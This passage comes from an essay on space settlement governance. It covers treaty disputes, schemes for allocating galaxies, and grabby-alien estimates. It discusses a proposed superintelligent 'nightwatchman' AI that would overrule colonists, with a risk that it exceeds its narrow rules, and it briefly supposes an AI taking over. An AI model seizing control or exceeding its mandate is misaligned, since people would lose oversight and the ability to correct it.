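The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Nautilus that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. Torres expects settlers to diverge as they evolve, and uses theories of how states behave when no authority stands above them to argue that the settlers would come into conflict. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of universal conflict "largely flawed" and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

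### Keeping promises at a distance

Agreements could reduce these dangers if the parties kept them. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run computations that produce pure pleasure, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. The two kinds of computation might look the same from outside, so neither could easily check that the other was keeping the deal. If Andy cheated from the start, Earl could honour the deal for two million years before the news reached him.

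The expansion of space eventually ends contact between groups of galaxies that gravity does not hold together. After the last message, neither side can detect or punish a broken agreement. If both expect cheating then, they have less reason to cooperate just before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the start of the agreement. But no fleet could cross the cosmic horizon either, so losing contact threatens promises about how people will live on the other side more than promises not to attack.

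Owners could gain a lot by agreeing to use their resources for shared goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Suppose each person values a galaxy used for some shared moral purpose, no matter who owns it, a thousandth as much as using their own galaxy for themselves. Acting alone, each would use their galaxy for themselves. If they all used their galaxies for the shared purpose instead, each would get 1,000 times as much value.

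Forethought proposes that every craft leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a narrow set of rules and have enough power to overrule anyone in the new colony. It would stop further craft from leaving without a copy of itself and prevent the settlers from stealing territory, building weapons that could destroy the universe or creating vast suffering. It could also enforce contracts between colonies. Settlers would govern themselves in all other matters.

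The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026. The supplement concedes that defining torture and slavery precisely may take considerable reflection by a superintelligence.

A badly chosen rule could last for billions of years, and a flaw shared by every copy of the nightwatchmen could endanger every colony at once. Using many different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The nightwatchmen would also have to monitor a great deal, perhaps including every large factory. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that they would enforce only their narrow rules. It suggests they could switch themselves off once the galaxies had lost contact, which would contain most disasters but leave nobody to prevent suffering.

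### What space law leaves open

The best time to agree on rules may be before anyone can seize much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes the dispute over whether those words ban only national claims or private ones as well. The wording also leaves unclear whether someone can own material after removing it from where it was found.

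Governments give different answers. According to The Space Review, the United States considers resource extraction compatible with the treaty and sees no need for a comprehensive international system. Norway and Austria look to the law of the sea, which treats the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and Ethiopia stresses equality among states. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025) reports that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have systems for licensing the use of space resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 offered another framework, but it did not gain the support of the major space powers, and no global body has clear authority.

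These disputes have had low stakes because, as Brookings Register notes, nobody has a viable business model for bringing space resources to Earth to sell. AI could raise the stakes quickly if it made self-expanding industry in space possible.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting what anyone can claim. Countries could ban some uses or require international approval for them. They could also agree now on rules that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The related *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes establishing that the existing treaty forbids grabbing resources on a "seizers keepers" basis, with negotiators keeping a replacement ready in case that fails.

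Delaying settlement would put few galaxies out of reach, but rivals would have to wait too. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that such broad agreement may be infeasible while a growing private industry has reasons to move ahead. It also warns that independent, ungoverned settlement could make later agreements much harder to reach. *Space Squatters Will Open the Final Frontier* (Zitelmann, 2026) instead welcomes settlement without prior permission. It points to settlers in the American West who occupied land before they had legal title, and argues that space has no indigenous population whose rights settlers could violate, but this leaves out the claims of everyone who arrives later.

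A fair initial division of space might not last. The July 2026 essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes the AI 2040 scenario's plan to let people trade their claims to space for property on Earth. It argues that the rich could buy up galaxies, which would make today's distribution of wealth permanent. The essay compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, control had passed to a few owners.

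A person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one galaxy, whereas extra mansions soon add little to a person's life. If people expected their wealth when advanced AI arrived to fix their share forever, they would also have a strong reason to get rich quickly and resist safety measures that slowed them down.

One remedy in the essay is to forbid the sale of cosmic shares, as countries forbid the sale of organs. Another is to allocate space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and deciding on each more distant shell later. At the density of stars near the Sun, the first stage would contain at most about 17 million stars, less than one part in 10¹³ of those within reach, so an early mistake would affect almost none of the total. *AI 2040*'s supplement suggests a version that distributes 10% immediately, another 10% after a century and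 another 10% after a millennium. Its first 10% would include about 2 billion galaxies.

A reader of the essay objected that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves. The author would count all of a person's clones as one claimant. Another reader argued that great inequality is never stable, because owners use their wealth to change the law and take more. *On owning galaxies* doubts that any such scheme would last, because even a well-meaning AI would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

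### Other civilizations

A treaty made on Earth would not bind a civilization that began elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when humans might meet such a civilization. Humanity seems to have appeared early, since many stars will last for trillions of years. The paper's explanation is that expanding, or "grabby", civilizations fill the universe and leave nowhere for latecomers to evolve, so any civilization like ours must arise before that happens.

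They set the model's three parameters from the number of unlikely steps in the history of life on Earth, when humanity appeared, and the absence of visible alien territory. They conclude that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that an expanding humanity might meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The low end is slightly less than case A, and the high end is only about 0.15% of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable.

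The estimate rests on a single known example of intelligent life and assumes that humanity arose at a typical time for civilizations that might expand. Olson says collisions between expanding civilizations could be quite likely, depending on how persuasive one finds this kind of reasoning.

If the model is right, delay leads to a greater loss of territory. If both sides expand at the same speed and would meet after T years, each side loses about 3/(2T) of its eventual territory for every year it alone waits. Across the model's range of meeting dates, that is 4 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but still less than one part in 100 million per year.

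Humans could settle the Local Group long before meeting another civilization, unless one were already very close. Case A is less secure, because craft travelling at half the speed of light would take about 650 million years to reach its edge and might find others already there.
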